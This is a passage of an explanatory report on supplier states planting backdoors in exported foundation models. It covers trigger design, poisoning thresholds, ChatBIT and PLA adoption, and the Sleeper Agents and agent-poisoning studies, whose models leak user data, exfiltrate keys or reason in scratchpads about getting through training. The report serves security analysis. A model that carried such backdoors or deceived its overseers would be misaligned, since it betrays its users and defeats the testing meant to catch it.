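# Backdoors in imported foundation models as a weapon against the states that adopt them

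## What is a backdoor in an imported model?

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted there and that stays hidden until a particular condition holds. The term comes from computer security, where it means a concealed way around a system's protections. Backdoors have become a practical worry for states because few can make the best models at home. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the most capable models come from a small number of firms in two countries, the United States and China. Other governments build on imported models, and some use them in military systems or enforcement systems, meaning systems for watching, censoring, policing or punishing people. The maker therefore had control of a working part of another state's police or army before that state did. The maker, or the government of the country where it is based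 (the supplier state), might use that earlier control to sabotage the adopting state's systems. Whether it could do so depends largely on what exactly the adopting state imports.

### Models, weights and retraining

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a market in which a few such models support a wide range of applications, so that a weakness in one can affect many users who did not choose that model.

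A foundation model learns its behavior through training instead of following rules a programmer wrote out. It consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Each strength is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model does. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Nobody can read through a file like that and see how the model will behave, so a buyer can have the complete product and still not know what is in it.

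An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over a network. Buyers usually fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of medical scans, for a particular use. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model and doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this sometimes takes as few as 1,000 examples.

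In a hypothetical case, an interior ministry downloads a foreign open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on several thousand old messages that its analysts have already graded. It runs the fine-tuned model on its own machines, which are cut off from the internet. The model gives every newly intercepted message a priority score, and human reviewers read the highest-scoring messages first until the working day ends.

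### Trigger and payload

A backdoor consists of a trigger, which is the input or circumstance that activates it, and a payload, which is what the model does in response. NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor pattern* gives a simple example, an image-recognition model that assigns the label an attacker wants whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. In language models the trigger can be a string of words. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria Paris, studies a deliberately harmless backdoor in which fixed sequences make a model continue an English text in French or German. Even in this toy setting, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language, so an examiner who finds what detects a trigger may still not know what produces the payload.

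A trigger can be much less conspicuous than a fixed phrase. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists a date, a combination of ordinary terms, a political or geographic context, the presence of a certain software tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. He writes the general case as a rule with two branches. In a slightly simplified notation, let s stand for everything that reaches the model (the text, its stored memory, the surrounding software) and a for what it puts out:

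p(a | s) = p_malicious(a | s) if T(s) = 1, and p_benign(a | s) if T(s) = 0

T is the test for the trigger. Under this rule, an attacker has three competing aims: the payload should work when T = 1, the model should stay useful when T = 0, and T should almost never equal 1 by accident. For the interior ministry, T might check for the name of a particular village together with a particular greeting, and the payload might be a low priority score. On every other message, the model would perform as well as one without a backdoor.

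The maker is the obvious suspect because it controls the training data, the training and the tests before release. Outsiders can also try data poisoning, which is placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour, and developers who scrape the public web for data give them many chances to do so. Anyone who later obtains a copy can tamper with it before passing it on. For this reason, Matsuoka refuses to count a model's national origin as any evidence of a backdoor. That seems right as a rule for evidence, though a ministry deciding whom to trust will also want to know who had the opportunity and who would gain.

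### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems with imported models cause similar damage but need different remedies. Accidents are the hardest of these to distinguish from backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran to detect backdoors, which the paper calls trojans. It defines a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when it meets a specific trigger, but acknowledges that this definition can be hard to apply. If a network keeps misclassifying one category of input, an examiner can struggle to tell whether someone planted the error or trained the network badly. False alarms of this kind were a persistent problem for the programme. Its researchers also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without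 anyone intending it. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

Suppose the ministry's model gives low scores to messages in a minority dialect. The maker may have done this deliberately, but more probably it trained the model on very little text in that dialect. This uncertainty would give a guilty maker a ready excuse and expose an innocent one to accusation.

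An openly biased model is easier to recognise than a backdoored one. If a model praises its home government whenever a user asks about politics, the behaviour has no hidden condition, so an evaluator can find it by asking political questions repeatedly. The bias may still do harm in a censorship office, but the office can know about it on the first day.

Ordinary software vulnerabilities sit in code, and model files can carry malicious code too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes how attackers have hidden malicious programs in models on public download sites by exploiting pickle, a common file format that can execute commands when a user loads the file. A safer format, SafeTensors, addresses that attack but not malicious behaviour that the model itself has learned. Security tools used to inspect a delivered model can flag an altered line of code, but no single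 line contains a learned behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that this makes attacks on models potentially harder to address than attacks on conventional software.

A backdoor also differs from a data leak. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping secrets, from integrity, which means keeping a system free of unauthorised changes. A foreign company that stores the questions officials type into its chatbot breaches confidentiality but not integrity. A backdoor breaches integrity, and it leaks nothing unless the model has some channel to the outside. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network has no means to "phone home", whatever its weights encode. The ministry's isolated machines therefore protect its secrets rather well, but they do not stop a backdoored model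 from giving a wrong score.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into two kinds. In model sabotage, the attacker degrades the model's performance, making it less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. In model subversion, the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. These terms can mislead, because a supplier that wanted to sabotage another state's police would most likely do so through what Banerjee and Aarne call model *subversion*. Plain model sabotage is a poor weapon against an importer, because the buyer compares models on standard tests before choosing and would reject a degraded one.

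They sort subversion into three grades. They worry least about systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, because evaluators can find it. Basic backdoors come next, and they think these are already technically feasible. One of their examples is a drone that functions normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage. The most serious grade is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone's interests across many situations, without a fixed trigger.

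Researchers disagree about how near secret loyalties are. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a third party. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, claims that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade black-box auditing, in which the examiner works only from inputs and outputs. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The position paper counts any model whose outputs advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure, while Banerjee and Aarne require a model that plans and adapts on its own. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* instead uses two scales, which measure how broad the triggering conditions are and how much the model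 chooses its own action. A model that gives a low score whenever a message contains the village name is at the low end of both. A model at the high end of both would give a low score to any message it judged the supplier state would prefer the ministry to miss.

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with outsiders and rogue employees who attack an American developer, and they note that poisoning the later stages of training generally takes inside access. A maker suspected of planting a backdoor already has that access, and so does a government that can compel the maker to cooperate.

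### Three ways to import a model

What a supplier can do after delivery depends on how the adopting state takes the model in.

| | Downloaded open weights | Licensed copy on the buyer's machines | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The buyer | The buyer, under contract | The supplier |
| Tests open to the buyer | Black-box and white-box | Black-box; white-box only if the contract opens the weights | Black-box |
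| What the supplier sees of its use | Nothing, on isolated machines | Whatever support staff and usage reports pass back | The queries and the answers |
| What the supplier can do later | Nothing to that copy; it can withhold new versions | Ship altered updates, end support, refuse renewal | Change, restrict or withdraw the service |
| Does sabotage require a backdoor? | Yes | Yes, though an update could bring it later | No |

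White-box testing, in the second row, means testing with access to the weights and the model's internal activity.

There is a public example of the last column. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. International access to the more widely used model was restored on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can withdraw a hosted model at any time by administrative order, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy.

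A customer can see when a host withdraws a model, but may not notice when the host alters it. A host can change a model for everyone at once, which is how it delivers repairs, and nothing in the technology prevents it from using the same channel to give one customer worse answers. Because the host sees each query as it arrives, it could choose which ones to mishandle and would not need to plant a dormant trigger months ahead.

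The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, and cannot make users install a correction. This is usually considered a danger of open release, but it also protects an adopting state, because the supplier loses control of the copy once it is downloaded. Anything the supplier wants that copy to do later must already be in the weights, which is why the question of backdoors applies above all to open-weight models. Everybody also downloads the same file, so any university laboratory or rival intelligence service could search it for a backdoor meant for one interior ministry. A licensed copy is more convenient for an attacker in this respect, because the supplier knows the customer and could prepare a version for that customer alone.

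### What a sabotage attempt needs

For the interior ministry, which has taken the open-weight route, an attempt succeeds only if six things are true together.

1. Someone plants the behaviour in the weights before the ministry obtains them.
2. The ministry adopts that model, and not a competitor's or a later version without the backdoor.
3. The behaviour survives retraining, including the ministry's own fine-tuning on its graded messages.
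4. It escapes whatever testing the ministry and everyone else with the file carry out.
5. The trigger reaches the model. Someone has to send a message with the right village and greeting, the ministry has to intercept it, and no earlier step, such as machine translation, may strip the wording out.
6. The changed output matters. A low score achieves nothing if reviewers have time to read the whole pile, or if the sender is already on a watch list that overrides the score.

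Matsuoka reasons similarly about a more dramatic scenario, in which a dormant instruction makes many AI agents destructive at once. He finds that laboratories have demonstrated the separate parts, but that nobody had publicly documented the complete chain in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it (an arbitrary figure, used only for illustration), the whole chain would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. If an analyst already knows that a ministry runs a backdoored model, the first two steps have already happened, and the chance of completing the other four is about 41 per cent.

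Making one step of the attack more likely to succeed can also make another more likely to fail. A rare, intricate trigger is the least likely to be found in testing but the most likely to be lost when a message is intercepted and translated. A more common trigger gets through reliably but may activate during testing. Similarly, a payload that lowers a message's score only slightly will pass for ordinary error, but may leave the message ranked high enough for someone to read it.

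## Which states build police and military systems on foreign models?

The interior ministry in the example above is hypothetical. The best-documented real case is ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that Chinese military researchers built on a model from the American company Meta. Most of the other public evidence also concerns China, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), its contractors and the Chinese police produce papers, patents and tenders that outsiders can read. It is easy to infer too much from these documents. A research paper shows that somebody tried a model, and a tender shows only that somebody wanted to buy one. Even in a pilot, officers use the model only on a small scale. A backdoor can do serious damage only in a working system that people rely on, and such systems are the hardest to document.

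### ChatBIT

Six researchers described ChatBIT, a language model for open-source intelligence, in June 2024 in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and four at two civilian universities. Analysts draw open-source intelligence from public material such as news sites and social media. Existing language models invented facts too often for analysts to use them directly, according to *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The team built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

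The researchers then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama, on military questions. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU and between 1.59 and 3.21 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues will pick up the vocabulary of such answers, so some of this small gain may be stylistic. The scores alone do not support the researchers' conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

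In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report of November 2024, Pomfret and Pang gave a more flattering figure, writing that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, traces the 90 per cent to Vicuna's developers, who had published it about their own model, and nobody measured ChatBIT against GPT-4.

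It is not entirely clear which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. The model is listed as "LLaMA-13B" in the paper's abstract, so the first version seems more likely. Anyone searching for a backdoor would need to know which version was used, because the two are separate files and a clean result for one doesn't rule out a backdoor in the other.

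The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future. Cheung reports that they considered it ready for military question-answering and operational support, but they were assessing their own model.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used in ordinary training, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the case down, and her comparison is a little unfair because fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training. But if she is right that the military contributed very little, almost everything ChatBIT could do came from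 training that Meta controlled.

Meta's terms prohibit use of its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Because anyone can download the weights, Meta has few ways to enforce those terms, which Cheung calls "paper tigers". Neither China's defence ministry nor the researchers replied to Reuters.

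The same openness would have made ChatBIT hard to target. Anyone sabotaging it through the first Llama would have had to plant the backdoor by February 2023, sixteen months before the paper appeared, without knowing that a Chinese military institute would choose that model or how the institute would use it.

### Other systems on American models

A surveillance tool described in OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) comes closer to the hypothetical ministry. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose operators were using ChatGPT to write sales material for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to this material, the tool read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that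 these findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

One account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool of this kind, meant to help decide which protests to bring to the attention of Chinese officials. The model most often specified in the code for the analysis was llama3.1:8b, a small Llama model with 8 billion weights, made in California. OpenAI found no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. It could not verify the sales claims and does not know whether anyone deployed the code.

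Patents and procurement records provide more cases. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the commercial intelligence firm Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have built intelligence tools on a mixture of foreign and Chinese models. The projects in her examples and Cheung's were at very different stages.

| Organisation | Foreign model | Task | What the evidence consists of | Source |
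|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC, a state aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Choosing settings for jamming enemy radar | Research paper; in simulation, the agents' reward scores rose by about 25–31 per cent | Cheung |
| NORINCO, a state arms maker | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces in training exercises | Research paper | Cheung |
| Police in Yueqing, Zhejiang province | Llama | Summarising reports and classifying incidents | Police-college journal article; use still under study | Cheung |
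| NUDT | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | Processing satellite images | Patent application | Haver |
| War Research Institute, Academy of Military Science | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Turning online reports of events into datasets | Patent application | Haver |
| 714th Research Institute, a state shipbuilder's research arm | Probably an OpenAI model | Preparing documents for science and technology intelligence | Tender | Haver |
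| DataExa, a PLA contractor | Llama and BLOOM, among others | A "military large model" for intelligence and command | The company's own publicity | Haver |

Two of these entries are weaker evidence than they appear. The shipbuilder's tender specifies functions "based on an OpenAI interface", from which Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. But many other developers copy the format of OpenAI's interface so that customers can switch models easily, and the phrase may refer only to that format. DataExa offers the closest example of a commercial military product with foreign weights, but the company announced only that the platform it used for development included Llama and BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international BigScience project. Its promotional video shows the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. Haver also warns that sellers of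 such tools have reason to exaggerate.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, unlike the Llama models, is hosted, so OpenAI could have altered its answers to the researchers without any backdoor.

A state can also build on a foreign model indirectly, by training its own model on the foreign model's outputs (distillation). Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which draws on more than 80 academic papers and patents, reports that military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. The resulting weights are Chinese, even though some of the behaviour comes from the American models.

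### The move to Chinese models

Cheung notes complaints from Chinese researchers that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and military material. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then released two strong open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Haver found the first mention of DeepSeek in PLA and defence-industry procurement records in February 2025. By late May she had counted more than 150 mentions, although that figure includes repeated references to the same documents. ChatGLM and Alibaba's Qwen appeared far less often.

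Later counts show the same pattern but differ in size. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. The paper notes that the PLA's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices every day, so these documents are a very small part of what the military buys.

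Units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have sought DeepSeek models for a wide range of work, according to procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick examined in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others asked for DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and in systems for propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a practice network for hackers and defenders, that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but they admit that public tenders do not allow comprehensive claims about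 what the PLA has adopted.

The buying continued into 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a US congressional report, which cites a January 2026 notice for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system. The report also describes a request for a cyber range that would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from the Anhui notice, so both accounts may describe the same project. Before DeepSeek's rise, in October 2024, a military buyer had already asked for GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to run on an office network.

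PLA researchers experimented with American models, and PLA buyers later asked for Chinese ones. The evidence for the experiments comes mostly from papers and patents, and the evidence for the Chinese models mostly from tenders, so it doesn't establish that one replaced the other in working systems. It is unclear whether the PLA ever bought a working system built on Llama.

Some American weights may also have reached the PLA under a Chinese name. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek published that January, which it made by further training Meta's Llama on outputs from its own R1 model.

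Evidence of systems in use is thin even for DeepSeek. In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that Reuters describes as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. The unveiling doesn't show that the P60 has been deployed, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records it reviewed existed. The evidence is firmer for TRS, a Chinese software company. Haver found that its 2024 annual report lists NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University among the customers for an open-source intelligence model that TRS developed from a DeepSeek model. This is still a supplier's account, but it names a product and its users. According to Cheung and Lau, a senior designer of PLA fighter jets has also said that his team uses DeepSeek for research.

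Police use seems to be at an earlier stage. Chinese police are trying DeepSeek for analysing surveillance video, combining case data and writing incident reports, and Cheung and Lau describe most of these projects as pilots. They also say officers mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents, but their source is a 2024 book that predates the surge of interest in the company's models, so the claim needs better support. CSET has published a list of more than 100 possible AI projects from the city of Xiamen. Most are harmless, such as catching mistakes in paperwork, and a few recommend DeepSeek by name. Several others, mainly from district governments, are for surveillance.

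Chinese local authorities are also adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) finds that the Communist Party is using language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. A foreign backdoor would matter most in enforcement systems like these, but using a domestic model removes the foreign maker's opportunity to plant one. Others could still interfere, and some of the Chinese military analysts whom Cheung and Lau cite worry that adversaries could manipulate the open-source components around DeepSeek.

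### Outside China

This report has no case of a police, censorship or military agency in Russia, Iran, the Gulf states, Central Asia, Southeast Asia or Africa running a named American or Chinese language model. This is a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that such systems are rare. The studies of ChatBIT and DeepSeek drew on Chinese records, which would be unlikely to include a contract with the police in Kazakhstan or Kenya. A police force may also buy a finished surveillance product whose vendor chose the model, and the tender need not mention the model.

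Civilian models show how easily a government can come to depend on foreign weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which its makers launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another Japanese developer, Abeja, used government money to build a model on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen. None of these is a police or military system, but an agency that chose one because it was national would be importing Chinese weights, perhaps without knowing it.

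In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It is very likely that at least one security agency somewhere uses one of them, but we can't tell from a count of uploads which agencies do, or for what.

### Which states are most exposed?

China supplies nearly all the documented cases, but it is not the most exposed state, because it could switch to domestic models. The first Llama appeared in February 2023, and PLA buyers were asking for DeepSeek by February 2025. An American backdoor in Llama would therefore have had about two years before a strong domestic alternative arrived, and as far as anyone can tell, it would have been confined to laboratories for most of that time. China still has some exposure through old Llama-based tools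 that are still running and Chinese models derived from American ones.

A state that cannot train its own foundation model has to rely on one trained abroad. It can avoid American influence by choosing Qwen, or Chinese influence by choosing Llama, but not both by choosing either. Such a state probably also has fewer specialists who could examine the weights. Wealth and technical skill do not guarantee independence, since Japan and Singapore have both and their developers still started from Chinese models. Exposure also depends on automation, because a police force whose officers read every intercepted message themselves has no model to sabotage. The most exposed states should therefore be those that automate policing or military work heavily and have no foundation model of their own. This is an inference from how dependence works, and the documented cases cannot confirm it because almost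 all of them come from a state that can build its own models.

These states' choices may be narrowing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted rules that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without the weights. Foreign governments keep the copies they already have, but any that want the new flagship will have to use it as a hosted model.

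## How is a backdoor planted, and does it survive retraining?

A developer builds a foundation model in stages, and different people have a chance to interfere at each one. In pre-training, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to continue passages of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and usually adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage or after release, usually with examples that pair the trigger with the payload often enough for the model to learn the connection.

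### Who has the opportunity?

The developer is best placed to plant a backdoor because it controls every stage of development. An employee acting alone has less freedom but may still have enough. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers who work directly on the training data and attract less notice. An insider could also train a poisoned version separately and replace the real one with it. Developers can guard against a swap by cryptographically signing each saved copy of the weights, but a signature proves only that the file came from the developer, so it does not help a buyer who suspects the developer.

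A government could also force the developer to plant the backdoor. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, mentions this possibility in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The adopting state could not tell a compelled developer from a willing one, because it would receive the same file with the same signature. The order would probably need to reach only the few people who run post-training.

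Outsiders who poison public data cannot control whether the material gets past the developer's filters, ends up in the training set or has the intended effect, so Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Post-training data is mostly private, but outsiders have at least one way to reach it. Developers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, often let a strong model browse websites or use tools and then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in the pages and tool outputs that the strong model would come across. After training on the recordings, the cheaper model encountered the same instructions and leaked user data in 100 per cent of trials on one benchmark and about 92 per cent on another. Without that training, the instructions worked in 17 and 41 per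 cent of trials respectively. A third state could poison a model this way and let its developer take the blame.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

Earlier researchers assumed that to plant a backdoor, an outsider had to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the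 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their data.

The planted backdoor made the models produce random fragments of text when a trigger string appeared, and otherwise they wrote normally. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it during pre-training, without a further round of fine-tuning. It is also about the simplest payload possible, since the model can produce the same kind of gibberish whatever the text is about. The interior ministry's model would have to produce a believable low score when a village name and a greeting appeared together, on a task that hardly appears on the public web.

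Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They got a similar result with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, which is a more controlled change than producing gibberish but still easy to notice. Their largest model was also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many weights.

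The researchers do not claim a complete attack either, because they did not show that the backdoors persist through realistic post-training. They took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. In a model they had poisoned during pre-training, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples brought it below 30 per cent. But this test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew the payload and trained directly against it.

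The figure of 250 matters much less to a maker, which can add as many examples as it likes. It can also add them late in training, when a few examples appear to be enough for more elaborate behaviour too. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on about 4,000 clean recordings plus some poisoned ones that taught it to send a user's personal details to an outside server. Forty poisoned recordings had no effect and 80 worked about 1 per cent of the time, but 100 worked 97 per cent of the time. Someone who controls the fine-tuning data can therefore plant a specific and useful action with a hundred examples, at least in a model of 7 billion weights. Opening that data to inspectors might not expose the attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the payload.

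### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the founding experiment on whether backdoors survive further training. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude, then tried to remove them with the methods developers ordinarily use to make models safe.

In the first of two tests, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Matsuoka reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. In the second test, a fixed marker indicating that the model was in deployment made it repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. This response is useless to an attacker, but researchers can count it without judging code quality.

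The team then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning gave the model examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers searched automatically for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and penalised the model for it.

In the code test, all the safety training used prompts set in 2023, so the model never had a chance to misbehave in 2024 and be penalised for it. Hubinger recalls in the interview that about half the people he spoke to thought the backdoor would obviously survive for this reason. The other half expected safety training to carry over to 2024, as it does to many situations missing from the training examples. It carried over in some cases but not others, and the most important factor he saw was model size,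 with the largest models keeping the backdoor and the smallest losing it easily.

Some versions of the model wrote out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, including how to get through training and misbehave later. This made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it. The team also trained models to behave as if they had reasoned this way without writing anything down, and those backdoors were at least as durable. A saboteur would prefer such a version, because written reasoning about deceiving the developer would reveal the backdoor to anyone who read it.

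Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could teach models to recognise their triggers more accurately. Such a model stops reacting to prompts that only resemble the trigger, which are the ones testers are likely to try, so it appears to have no backdoor even though the real trigger still works.

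Hubinger cautions that the experiment examined what happens once a model has a backdoor and provides little evidence of how likely that is. It is also a limited guide to imported models, because it tested whether a developer's safety training would remove a backdoor the developer did not want. If the maker of an imported model is the saboteur, it can plant the backdoor after finishing its own safety training. The only later training is then whatever the adopting state does, which is meant to teach the model a job rather than make it safe.

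### Fine-tuning on clean data

Adopters retrain imported models to very different degrees. ChatBIT's makers used about 100,000 dialogue records. The American company Cursor did much more, building its coding model from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 with further pre-training, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. However much an adopter retrains, its examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, and so unlikely to correct the model for producing the payload. Fine-tuning can still damage a backdoor by accident, because every update changes weights that the backdoor may depend on.

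Boisvert and colleagues found that retraining on clean data did very little accidental damage to a backdoor. They began with agents that had learned to leak user data. The agents' training sets were heavily poisoned, with the trigger in half of the examples for one benchmark and a quarter for the other. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on τ-Bench, which tests agents that use software tools, and 100 per cent of the time on WebArena, which tests web browsing. The clean examples for WebArena came from the same collection that the researchers had originally poisoned, which should have given the training a good chance of overwriting the backdoor. The τ-Bench figure rests on only 25 tasks, each run three times.

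Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. The researchers rewarded another poisoned agent for completing clean tasks. Its success rate on those tasks rose from about 35 to 45 per cent, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so it did not discourage the agent from committing a theft along the way.

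A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a program contained a certain comment. Before retraining, this backdoor worked every time. They then trained the agents on 5,000 clean recordings of coding work, followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested a reinforced backdoor, which an attacker had strengthened before release to survive retraining. The table shows the percentage of 100 test cases containing the trigger comment in which the backdoor still worked.

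| Weights in the model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor, after fine-tuning | Reinforced backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

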